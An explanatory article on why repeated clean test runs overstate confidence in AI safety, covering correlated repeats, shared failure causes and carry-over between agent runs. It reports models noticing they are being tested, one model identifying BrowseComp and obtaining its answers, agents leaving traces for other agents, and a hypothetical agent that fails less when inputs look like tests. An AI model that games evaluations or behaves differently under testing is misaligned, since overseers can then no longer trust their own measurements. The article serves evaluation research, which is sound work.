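# Why repeating a test does not shrink the error when the tested system adapts

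## What repeated passes show about a system that does not change

Repeated testing means running a system many times and counting the failures to estimate how often it will fail in later use. Surgeons use it for operations, engineers for machinery, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) for language models and agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. A developer who sees no failures in a long series of runs will usually want to make a claim about how the system will behave after release, and customers and regulators then have to judge that claim.

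Most such claims assume that repeated checks increase confidence. One test may miss a fault, but a hundred tests are unlikely to all miss it. This reasoning is sound for a system that behaves the same way in every run, and the arithmetic is short. It can fail when the system adapts, meaning that its behaviour in a run depends on earlier tests or on whether the run is a test.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an agent ever deletes a user's data without permission. The developer writes 500 scenarios in which this could happen, runs the agent 20 times on each, and sees no such deletion in 10,000 runs. A set of test runs like this, with no failures, is called a clean result. The failure rate is the probability that a single run shows the behaviour being tested for. Real use, or deployment, means the runs that the developer's claim is about, not the test runs.

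### The chance of a clean result

If a system fails each run with probability p, it passes a single run with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, it passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. A system with a 1% failure rate passes 100 runs in a row about 37% of the time, so 100 passes are only weak evidence against a failure rate of 1%. The probability that it passes 299 runs in a row is just below 5%.

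Testers mostly need the formula in reverse, because they know n and want to know which failure rates a clean result makes implausible. By convention, they exclude every rate at which a clean result would have a probability below 5%. The largest remaining rate, U, solves (1 − U)^n = 0.05, and statisticians call it the one-sided 95% upper bound. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − U) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is very nearly −3 and ln(1 − U) is very nearly −U for small U, the bound is about 3/n. That is about 1% for 299 clean runs and 0.03%, or one run in about 3,300, for the developer's 10,000 runs.

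In medicine the shortcut is called the "rule of three". *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its use, under regulatory requirements, for side effects that no patient in a trial has shown. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who claimed series of operations with no deaths or complications, provided the series had more than 30 patients.

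The number of tests needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the fault. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that a bound of 0.1% takes about 2,995 clean cases for software that reads financial documents. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies the formula to AI systems that translate plain descriptions into a formal engineering language. The final output passed a conformance check in all 604 cases, which gives a bound of about 0.5%. The paper limits this figure to cases from the same mixture of four AI back ends and does not extend it to arbitrary inputs. Because the output had gone through rounds of correction guided by the check, the figure bounds how often the whole procedure fails the check, and first attempts may fail far more often.

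The developer's clean result does not exclude any rate below 0.03%, though people often misread the bound as an estimate of zero. A rate of 0.03% would still produce 300 deletions in a million runs. The 95% means that if the true rate were 0.03% or more, at most one in twenty such test campaigns would come back clean. It is often misread as the probability that the true rate lies under the bound, but calculating that probability also requires a judgment, made before the test, about which rates are likely.

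### Multiplying checks and multiplying evidence

Suppose a fault is either present or absent, and each of three checks misses it one time in ten. If the checks err independently, the probability that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general form for layers of computer security, where the probability that an attack gets past every layer is the product of the layers' separate miss probabilities.

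Multiplying failure probabilities in this way is valid only if the failures are independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards, each with a failure probability of 0.1. The probability that all ten fail together is 0.0000000001 if they are independent, but 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated, because each then fails exactly when the others do and nine of the ten add nothing. Experience with software suggests that real failures are often far from independent. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately to a common specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would if their failures were independent, and a later repetition with 48 programs from AI coding agents also found substantial common failure.

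The same multiplication applies to beliefs, using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the odds after the observation. A check that misses the fault one time in ten and never raises a false alarm passes with probability 0.1 if the fault is present and 1 if it is absent. Each pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, so three independent passes have a ratio of 0.001. Someone who started at even odds that the fault was there ends at 1 to 1,000. Someone who started at 9 to 1 in favour of the fault ends at 9 to 1,000, or just under 1%. The probability that the fault is there after three passes is therefore different from the one-in-a-thousand probability that the checks would miss it, because it also depends on the starting odds.

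*A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, illustrates the rule with two boxes of balls. Drawing a white ball makes one box thirteen times more credible than the other. If the ball is put back, the box is shaken well and a second draw is also white, the factor of thirteen applies again, for a total of 169. Shaking the box makes the second draw new evidence. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the contrasting example of an HIV test that detects every infection but wrongly flags 1% of healthy patients. One positive result multiplies the odds of infection by 100. Repeating the same test would probably give the same result, because whatever caused a false positive would still be in the patient's blood, and the second positive would then add no evidence.

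### How much a clean result can certify

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares two hypotheses about how often a model fails when given prompts meant to draw out harmful output. One is an "elevated" failure rate p, and the other is an "acceptable" rate rp, where r is a fraction. Kaur mostly sets r at one half, the improvement that safety reports most often claim. If the model passes all n prompts, the likelihood ratio of the elevated rate to the acceptable one is [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n.

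Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can move the odds within a fixed testing budget. A clean result sets the ceiling in the direction of safety because it is the strongest evidence the test can give for the lower rate. The ceiling falls quickly as the harm becomes rarer. A clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, cuts the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of about 14. The same result cuts the odds of a 0.1% rate against a 0.05% rate by a factor of only about 1.3 (a likelihood ratio of 0.77).

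This implies a boundary rate below which no clean result within the budget can move the odds as far as the tester requires. If τ is the required likelihood ratio and N is the largest number of independent trials the budget allows, the boundary is approximately −ln τ / (N(1 − r)). With 100,000 trials, r at one half and a modest requirement that the odds halve, it is about 0.0014%. For the developer's 10,000 runs, if they are independent, it is about 0.014%, rising to 0.046% if the odds have to fall tenfold.

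Kaur derives the requirement, τ, from how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay needlessly, and from the odds before the test. A regulator who starts at even odds and regards an unsafe release as a hundred times worse than a needless delay needs a ratio of 0.01. That takes 915 clean prompts for a harm rate of 1%, about 9,200 for 0.1% and about 92,000 for 0.01%. The developer's runs would satisfy this regulator for a harm rate of 0.1% but fall far short for 0.01%.

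Kaur also compares a clean result with a single observed failure, and reports that at a rate of 1% with 520 prompts the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. A single failure also favors the lower rate, though less strongly, because 520 prompts should produce about five failures at a 1% rate and between two and three at 0.5%. With 520 prompts, one failure begins to count against the system when the elevated rate is below about 0.27%, and it outweighs a clean result below about 0.13%. On the separate question of whether the model can produce the harmful output at all, one reproducible failure is close to decisive, while a clean result provides almost no evidence.

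Kaur then audits eight published test suites of 250 to 2,100 items each. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to exclude a harm rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed to exclude 0.1%. Zero failures give an upper bound of 0.57% on AdvBench and 0.14% on the largest suite. Comparing two models takes more prompts, about 3,679 per model to detect a halving of a 1% harm rate with 80% reliability. The audited suites have a chance of about 15% to 59% of detecting that difference. The audit uses only assumed harm rates and the size of each suite, so it assesses sample sizes and not the quality of the questions. One suite, XSTest, measures needless refusals rather than harm.

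The table gives Kaur's figures for how often a system with a given failure rate would produce a clean result anyway.

| True failure rate | 520 runs | 2,100 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

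### Three assumptions

These calculations support a claim about real use only under three assumptions:

- The failure rate is the same in every run.
- Given that rate, the runs are independent, so that knowing the outcome of one run does not help to predict another.
- Test runs resemble real use closely enough for the failure rate to be the same in both.

Authors who apply the formula to AI systems often state its assumptions. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) runs identical prompts many times and treats each response as an independent trial of a stateless system. Broadwater calls this a practical approximation and warns that correlation between responses would make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic. The developer's 20 runs of each scenario raise this problem, since repeats of one scenario tend to resemble each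 other more than runs of different scenarios do. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) separates the part of the variance that such repeats reduce from the part they do not.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next run will produce a kind of failure not seen in any earlier run. The basic guarantee requires test inputs to be drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the same one the system will meet in deployment. The paper also offers an extension for tasks from another distribution.

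Tests need to resemble real use. Kaur gives a short proof that, without some assumption linking the two, a clean result places no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. All the failures could occur on a group of inputs that the test almost never includes and that real users submit almost all the time. Actual test prompts differ from ordinary traffic. When Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary users, and prompts written to provoke harm may be much closer to what real attackers send.

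### Four routes of adaptation

The formula is not specific to AI, and its assumptions can fail for a drug or a machine. With AI systems, they can also fail because the tests themselves change the system's behaviour or because the system responds to being tested. This can happen in four main ways.

An agent may have a memory that persists between runs, such as notes, summaries of past sessions or a database of earlier work. The outcome of run 50 can then depend on what happened in run 49, and the failure rate can drift as the memory fills. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices. They found that the premises behind these practices included that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process, and that evidence stays valid until someone declares a change to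 the system. They argue that agents weaken both premises. An agent that retains state is no longer the same test object a week later, even if nobody has changed its configuration. They infer this from how agents and testing methods work, and did not run an experiment.

Earlier runs may also leave traces in the test environment. If the developer does not restore it, the agent may find a file, a changed database record or a log entry from an earlier run. Erasing the agent's memory does not remove these traces, because they are stored outside the agent.

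A third route is recognition of the test, which requires no link between runs. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute tested four models in simulated work as research assistants inside an AI company. The researchers found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 17.1% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%, respectively. These counts leave out cases where a model recognized the test without saying so, and a mention does not show that recognition changed the model's behavior. The researchers caution that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it, and their tests could miss such a model.

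The remaining way a model can become fitted to the test is through its developers. They may retrain it on the scenarios it failed, or try several versions and release the one that passed. Even if the final runs are independent and the model doesn't change during them, the tested version may have been produced or chosen because it does well on this test. For the inference to be valid, Kaur requires that passing reflect a general property of the model and not merely that it has learned to pass.

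### Error that more runs do not remove

Statisticians divide the error of an estimate into variance and bias. Variance is the scatter that comes from having seen only a limited number of runs. Bias is the distance between the value on which the estimate settles after very many runs and the value that the tester wants to know. If the failure rate is p in tests and q in real use, and the test runs are independent, the expected squared error of the observed failure fraction, taken as an estimate of q, is

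p(1 − p)/n + (p − q)².

The number of runs appears only in the left-hand term, the variance. With a hundred times as many runs, the typical scatter is ten times smaller, but the squared bias, (p − q)², is unchanged.

Repeated tests can mislead a careful tester even when the model has fixed weights (the numbers set by training) and no memory. Suppose the developer's agent is such a model, the developer restores the environment before every run, and the runs are independent. The agent fails in 0.01% of runs when the input looks like a test and in 1% of runs in real use. It has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 test runs, and the developer would then report an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. That bound is correct for further tests of the same kind, but the failure rate in real use is about 33 times the bound.

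Extending the campaign to a million runs would produce about 100 failures and a very precise estimate of 0.01%. The typical scatter would shrink from 0.01 to 0.001 percentage points, while the bias would stay at 0.99 points. By the law of large numbers, the observed average converges on the failure rate in tests. How far that rate can differ from the rate in real use depends on how well the agent can tell a test from real use, and the developer's pass count contains no information about that.

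## Counting how many independent tests a set of repeats is worth

The developer's 10,000 runs are 20 repeats of each of 500 scenarios, but the 0.03% bound is calculated as if they were 10,000 independent tests. They are worth fewer than that even if the agent has no memory, starts every run in a restored environment and cannot tell a test from real use. Scenarios differ in how likely they are to lead to a deletion, and after a few safe runs of one scenario, more repeats of it provide little evidence about the others. This loss comes from how the developer chose the runs, not from adaptation.

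Suppose the agent's failure rate, averaged over all scenarios of this kind, is 0.4%. If every scenario has that same rate, 10,000 clean runs are practically impossible. But the agent might delete data every time in one scenario out of 250 and never in the rest. Repeating a scenario then gives no new information, and the developer gets a clean result whenever the 500 scenarios include none of the bad ones, which has a probability of about 13%.

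### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, r, measures where a set of repeats lies between these extremes. It is the share of the variance in the results that comes from differences between scenarios rather than between repeats of the same scenario. If B is the variance of the scenarios' failure rates and W is the average variance of runs within a scenario, then r = B/(B + W). The correlation is 0 when all scenarios have the same failure rate and 1 when each scenario either always fails or never does.

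If a single result has variance V, two repeats of the same scenario have covariance rV. The average of m repeats then has variance

(V/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

Independent runs would give V/m. The factor in brackets is called the design effect, and *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Kish's work on survey sampling. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective number of tests, which is the number of independent runs that would provide as much information.

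For m repeats of one scenario, the effective number of independent tests is m/(1 + (m − 1)r). It rises with m but never exceeds 1/r. At r = 0.7, 20 repeats are worth 1.40 independent tests, and no number of repeats is worth more than 1.43. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) solves the formula for the number of observations a target requires, which goes to infinity as the target approaches 1/r. At r = 0.7, raising the effective number from 1.40 to 1.42 takes about 50 more repeats.

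### The developer's bound after the correction

With r = 0.7 and 20 repeats, the design effect is 14.3. The 10,000 runs count as about 700 independent tests, and the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.43% instead of 0.03%. The table shows the same calculation for other values of r.

| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Effective number of tests | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
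| 0.1 | 2.9 | 3,448 | 0.09% |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 1,493 | 0.20% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 952 | 0.31% |
| 0.7 | 14.3 | 699 | 0.43% |
| 0.9 | 18.1 | 552 | 0.54% |
| 1 | 20 | 500 | 0.60% |

This is an approximation for rare failures, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, while the chance of a clean result depends on exactly how failure rates vary between scenarios. A more careful calculation models that variation. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, use a model in which each item's rate comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With r = 0.7, that model gives the developer a bound of about 0.26%, so each scenario's 20 clean repeats count as about 2.3 tests. This is more than the 1/r limit because that limit applies to the precision of an average. Further repeats still help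 very little, and 40 per scenario would lower the bound only to 0.23%.

The 0.6% in the last row does not depend on a model or on the value of r. A scenario is no more likely to pass all 20 runs than to pass one, so counting each scenario once is always safe if the scenarios are independent draws. A clean result cannot be used to estimate r, because when every run passes there is no variance to divide between scenarios and repeats. The developer has to take r from other tests and defend that choice, or report 0.6%.

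The original 0.03% bound still holds, but only for the average failure rate on these same 500 scenarios if the developer runs them again. Differences between the scenarios' failure rates only make the bound more cautious, because for a given average, seeing no failures is most likely when all the rates are equal. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* finds a similar difference in coding scores. The usual margin of error, which pools all runs as if they were independent, was about half as wide as it should be for claims about new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for claims about the problems already in the test.

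### Measured correlations between runs

Zhang and Martinez collected 52,500 judgements from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model judged whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per answer, under three prompts. On a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, r was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The correlation had no apparent relation to model size.

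The models often repeated the same mistake. A statistical method that assumed the judgements were independent counted this consistency as accuracy, so it underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set. A developer who asks a model ten times whether a log shows a deletion may therefore learn little more than by asking once.

Correlations were similar in programming. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* reports on 16 models that attempted 99 problems, five times under each of two prompts. The correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. At the median of 0.744, five runs are worth about 1.26 independent ones. On average, the models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margin of error by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most. The models ran at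 a low randomness setting, and a higher one would probably make repeats more varied.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran agents on most questions 64 times. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tool use, the correlation for two models with web search ranged from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model and the difficulty level. At 0.304, 64 runs of a question are worth 3.2 independent runs, and at 0.774 they are worth 1.3. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents, the correlation ranged from 0.496 to 0.735 across eight systems.

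Some studies find lower correlations. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 with about 20 runs per prompt, so its 2,400 runs gave as much information as 407 independent runs. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which examines errors in an agent's own memory store, found a correlation of 0.077 across ten runs on each of 36 facts.

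The 0.7 in the example is an assumption, because none of these studies measured the correlation between repeats for a safety failure. Most of them counted right and wrong answers, which are far more common than the deletions the developer is looking for. The lowest GAIA correlation came from a model that answered only 6.6% of the hardest questions correctly. This might suggest that rarer outcomes are less correlated, but there are just 26 questions at that level. A rare failure that depends on one unusual feature of a scenario could just as well have a correlation near 1.

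The scenarios may also resemble one another. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) tested two small language models on prompts from four sets of attacks, which they grouped by similarity of meaning. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the same were true of the developer's 500 scenarios, they would be worth only 89 to 385 independent ones, and the cautious bound of 0.6% would rise to between 0.8% and 3.4%.

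### When one cause lets every check pass

The design effect reduces how much evidence each repeat adds, but the developer can still gain more by adding scenarios. A cause that affects every check at once limits the total evidence, no matter how many scenarios the developer adds. For example, the scoring software may fail to register deletions, or the system may recognise every test and behave well in all of them.

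Let c be the probability that an unsafe system passes every check for some such reason. Otherwise, it passes each check independently with probability q. If a safe system always passes, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe after n passes is

c + (1 − c)qⁿ.

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not change. The passes can therefore never favour safety by more than 1/c to 1.

If c = 1% and each check misses an unsafe system half the time, ten independent passes would favour safety by 1,024 to 1, but with the shared cause they favour it by about 91 to 1. A hundred independent passes would favour it by about 10³⁰ to 1, but with the shared cause the ratio is just under 100 to 1, so the last 90 checks add little evidence. Someone who started at 9 to 1 in favour of the system being unsafe would still think it had about an 8% chance of being unsafe, however many more passes followed.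 A regulator who required a likelihood ratio of 0.01, as in Kaur's example, could never reach that ratio by adding passes.

The value of c is a judgement about the tests and the system. It can't be calculated from the number of passes, because the shared cause can let an unsafe system pass every test, which gives it the same record as a safe one.

Unanimous results can even reduce confidence. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) model a police identity parade in which each witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time, figures they take or derive from experiments. They assume that 1% of parades are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that in those parades each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three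 unanimous witnesses and falls to about 59% after ten. Ten witnesses would rarely all agree in a fair parade, so their agreement suggests a biased one.

Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to cryptography, where a computer repeatedly tests whether a number is prime. They calculate that ignoring rare computing errors can understate the chance of a wrong result by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

The developer's confidence levels off without falling, as long as a safe agent would be expected to pass every run. It can fall if the scoring software sometimes raises false alarms. Suppose the software wrongly reports a deletion once in 1,000 runs. Working software would then give about ten false alarms in 10,000 runs, and only about one in 22,000 sets of 10,000 runs would have none. If there was a 1% chance beforehand that the software was broken and passed every run, a clean result makes it more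 than 200 times as likely to be broken as working, even if the agent is perfectly safe.

### Separately written programs that failed together

Engineers have long tried to avoid shared faults by having separate teams build the same thing. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. The method's reliability calculation multiplies the programs' failure probabilities, as a tester might multiply the miss probabilities of several checks.

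Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs.

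The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and these included subtle mistakes in geometry and numerical precision. The programmers had worked separately but found the same parts of the problem difficult.

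The experiment covered one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. Some of the method's supporters criticised the work, and the two answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would not greatly reduce these shared failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

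In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They accepted 48 programs, written in three languages by agents from five systems. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common shared error was computing the wrong kind of circle around three points. Changing the agent or the language did not remove the correlation. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

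### New scenarios and different methods

The developer would lower the bound more by adding new scenarios than by adding repeats. At r = 0.7, running 2,000 scenarios five times each would lower the approximate bound from 0.43% to 0.11% with the same 10,000 runs. Running 10,000 scenarios once each would bring it back to 0.03%. Mustahsan and colleagues find the same for accuracy scores. With 400 runs and typical correlation, four runs of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs of ten tasks. The new scenarios have to differ in substance, since rewordings of an old one would mostly fall into the same group.

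Repeats are still useful. Two or three per scenario are enough for a rough estimate of r when some runs fail, and more can be worthwhile when scenarios are expensive to write. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* reports that repetition becomes worthwhile when a new problem costs about 3.5 times as much as a run, and that five runs per problem were the best choice only when a new problem cost about 88 times as much.

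The developer needs checks that fail for different reasons when a shared cause can make every repeat of a test fail. Suppose a second method also has a 1% chance of being unable to detect an unsafe system. If the two methods fail independently, both fail with probability 0.01%, and the limit on the evidence rises from 100 to 10,000. If there is also a 0.1% chance that a single cause makes both methods fail, the limit is only about 900.

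Repeats that differ only on the surface can still fail together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from one model. Varying the prompts made little difference, with 44% for mixed prompts and 42% for a single prompt. Shared failures were also more common on unusual inputs, such as values at the limits of what the problem allowed, which are often what a safety test most needs to cover.

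A method also has to separate safe systems from unsafe ones. Kaur's example is an attack that draws harmful output from a model with probability 0.9 if the model is unsafe and 0.1 if it is acceptable. If an unsafe model responds harmfully to 0.1% of ordinary benchmark prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%, one failed attack provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 benchmark prompts that produce no harmful output. An attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence, however many times the tester repeats it.

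## Checking that nothing carries over from one run to the next

The effective number of tests accounts for scenarios that differ in difficulty, but it assumes that the agent starts every run in the same condition. That assumption fails when there is carry-over, meaning that one run affects a later one through memory or leftover traces. In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) propose that testers count two runs separately only if they have blocked each relevant route between the runs or shown that it cannot change either result.

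### Places where state persists

Such routes run through at least seven places, and each needs its own reset.

| Where state sits | What a reset consists of | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Starting a new session with an empty history | Summaries and preferences that the agent saved to long-term memory |
| A memory store | Deleting the store or restoring a saved copy | Backups, search indexes and notes in ordinary files |
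| Files and accounts | Rebuilding the machine from a saved image | Accounts, access keys and uploads on outside services |
| Shared tools, such as a database or job queue | Restoring the data and checking it | Changes that an earlier run requested but the tool has not yet made |
| Other agents | Restarting all of them together | Messages in transit, and agents the tester does not control |
| The open web | Blocking access or supplying saved copies of pages | If access stays open, every page that earlier runs created |
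| A model served by its provider | Requesting a fixed version | Changes to filters, hidden instructions or serving software |

Casheekar and Tangirala show how a delayed change can defeat a reset. They replayed fixed tool calls in pairs of runs, without a language model. The first run asked a shared service to change a value, and the second began with fresh task files. In all 150 pairs with a delay of 25 to 250 milliseconds, the change arrived late and spoiled the second run's score. This never happened in 200 pairs where the tester waited for the change to finish, restored the value and checked it before starting the second run. The researchers built the fault into the system, so these counts don't show how common it is.

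Scoring software can also leave changes behind. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose scoring step resets the database, replays the correct solution and doesn't restore the agent's changes. The benchmark's own software is unaffected because it doesn't read the database again, but a tester who scores the run separately afterwards sees the correct solution instead of the agent's work. An agent that only said goodbye passed the database check this way. A similar fault in the developer's software could hide a deletion.

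Readers of published results often cannot check any of this. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public documents of ten agent tests. Eight state explicitly what they reset or deliberately keep, but only three give explicit evidence that runs are separate. None gives a general rule for operations still unfinished when the agent stops, though this doesn't apply to two of the tests. Only one reviewer classified the documents, and the developers may have safeguards they have not published.

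A served model differs from the other places because the tester cannot restore it. If the provider changes the model during the test, the failure rate can shift even though no run has affected another. The tester can check for this by sending the same control prompts at the beginning, middle and end.

### Traces that agents left on the web

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In March 2026, Anthropic reported an unexpected form of carry-over when it tested its model Claude Opus 4.6 on the benchmark. Some commercial websites automatically create a lasting page for each search, with the search terms in its address, so the agents' searches left public records of their guesses and partial solutions. Later agents found these pages, and one correctly inferred that they were old queries rather than answers and that several AI agents had already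 worked on the same puzzle. Restoring the agents' own machines would not have removed the pages, and Anthropic found that blocking particular web addresses was not enough to prevent contamination.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports scores corrected for questions that the model had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic flagged 11 such questions (0.87% of the total) in a multi-agent setup, in which one agent delegates research to others, and three (0.24%) in the best single-agent setup. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions, the model still answered eight correctly, so the multi-agent score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

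According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, in two of the 11 cases the model worked out that it was being tested, identified the benchmark and obtained the answers. It tried the same on 16 other questions and failed. The two successes are 0.16% of the questions, while the higher rates include every kind of unintended solution.

None of these figures measures how much the leftover search pages affected the results. An unintended solution may not involve carry-over. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes the simpler case in which a search finds a page containing both the test question and its answer. Such a page helps the first run as much as the last, whereas the agents' own traces accumulate as testing continues.

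Agents can also deliberately leave traces for each other. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test that the institute ran in July 2026, with 122 runs and open internet access. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left.

### Safety in agents that keep their memory

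Several studies have measured whether stored experience changes how safely an agent behaves. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models memories built only from harmless tasks, then tested them on harmful requests. The models complied more often in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. On a set of harmful web-browsing tasks, GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%.

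The extra text in the prompt does not explain the increase. In a second experiment, where the memory grew as the agent worked, GPT-4o's rate on the browsing tasks reached 51%, compared with 38% when Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with additional instructions of the same length. Safety did not recover as the agents continued to work.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger change in a single coding agent. After the agent had summarized its past work into strategies for three rounds, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

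Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, tracked how an office assistant's safety changed as its memory grew. They built the memory from a stream of routine messages and, after every 200 messages, gave the assistant the same 40 requests. The assistant could read its memory during these checks but not add to it. The researchers counted a violation only if the same model answered safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to something stored.

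In a simulated medical practice and a simulated university office, violation rates reached about 30% to 50% with memory systems that searched widely through old records. With a system that favoured recent entries, the rate stayed flat, often at 10% to 20%. These rates are much higher than normal use would produce, because the researchers chose requests that had caused violations in a pilot. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The measure counts only cases in which memory made a safe answer unsafe, so it misses any in which memory helped.

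Stored preferences can also affect tasks to which they don't apply. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 105 scenarios designed to provoke this, for example with a memory that the user is impatient or likes to save money. The models chose worse tool settings in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral.

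Carry-over can also make an agent look safer. Zhao and colleagues found that memories of refusing harmful tasks reduced the damage, although the agents also refused some harmless requests. The developer's agent may be more cautious in later scenarios if it remembers holding back in earlier ones. Customers would mostly give it harmless work, which would fill its memory with examples of completing tasks, so the failure rate could be higher in real use than in the test.

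### Comparing early runs with late runs

A tester can check for carry-over by putting all the runs in random order and comparing the early ones with the late ones. The random order prevents the tester from mistaking a group of difficult scenarios near the beginning for a change in the agent. It does not prevent carry-over itself. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the messages that went into memory, in most of the systems violations still rose with the amount stored.

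Suppose an agent fails 15 times in 1,000 runs, with 12 failures in the first 500 and 3 in the last 500. The failure rate has fallen from 2.4% to 0.6%. If a run's position made no difference, each failure would be equally likely to fall in either half. Under that assumption, Fisher's exact test gives a 1.7% chance of 12 or more failures in the first half, and about a 3.4% chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction.

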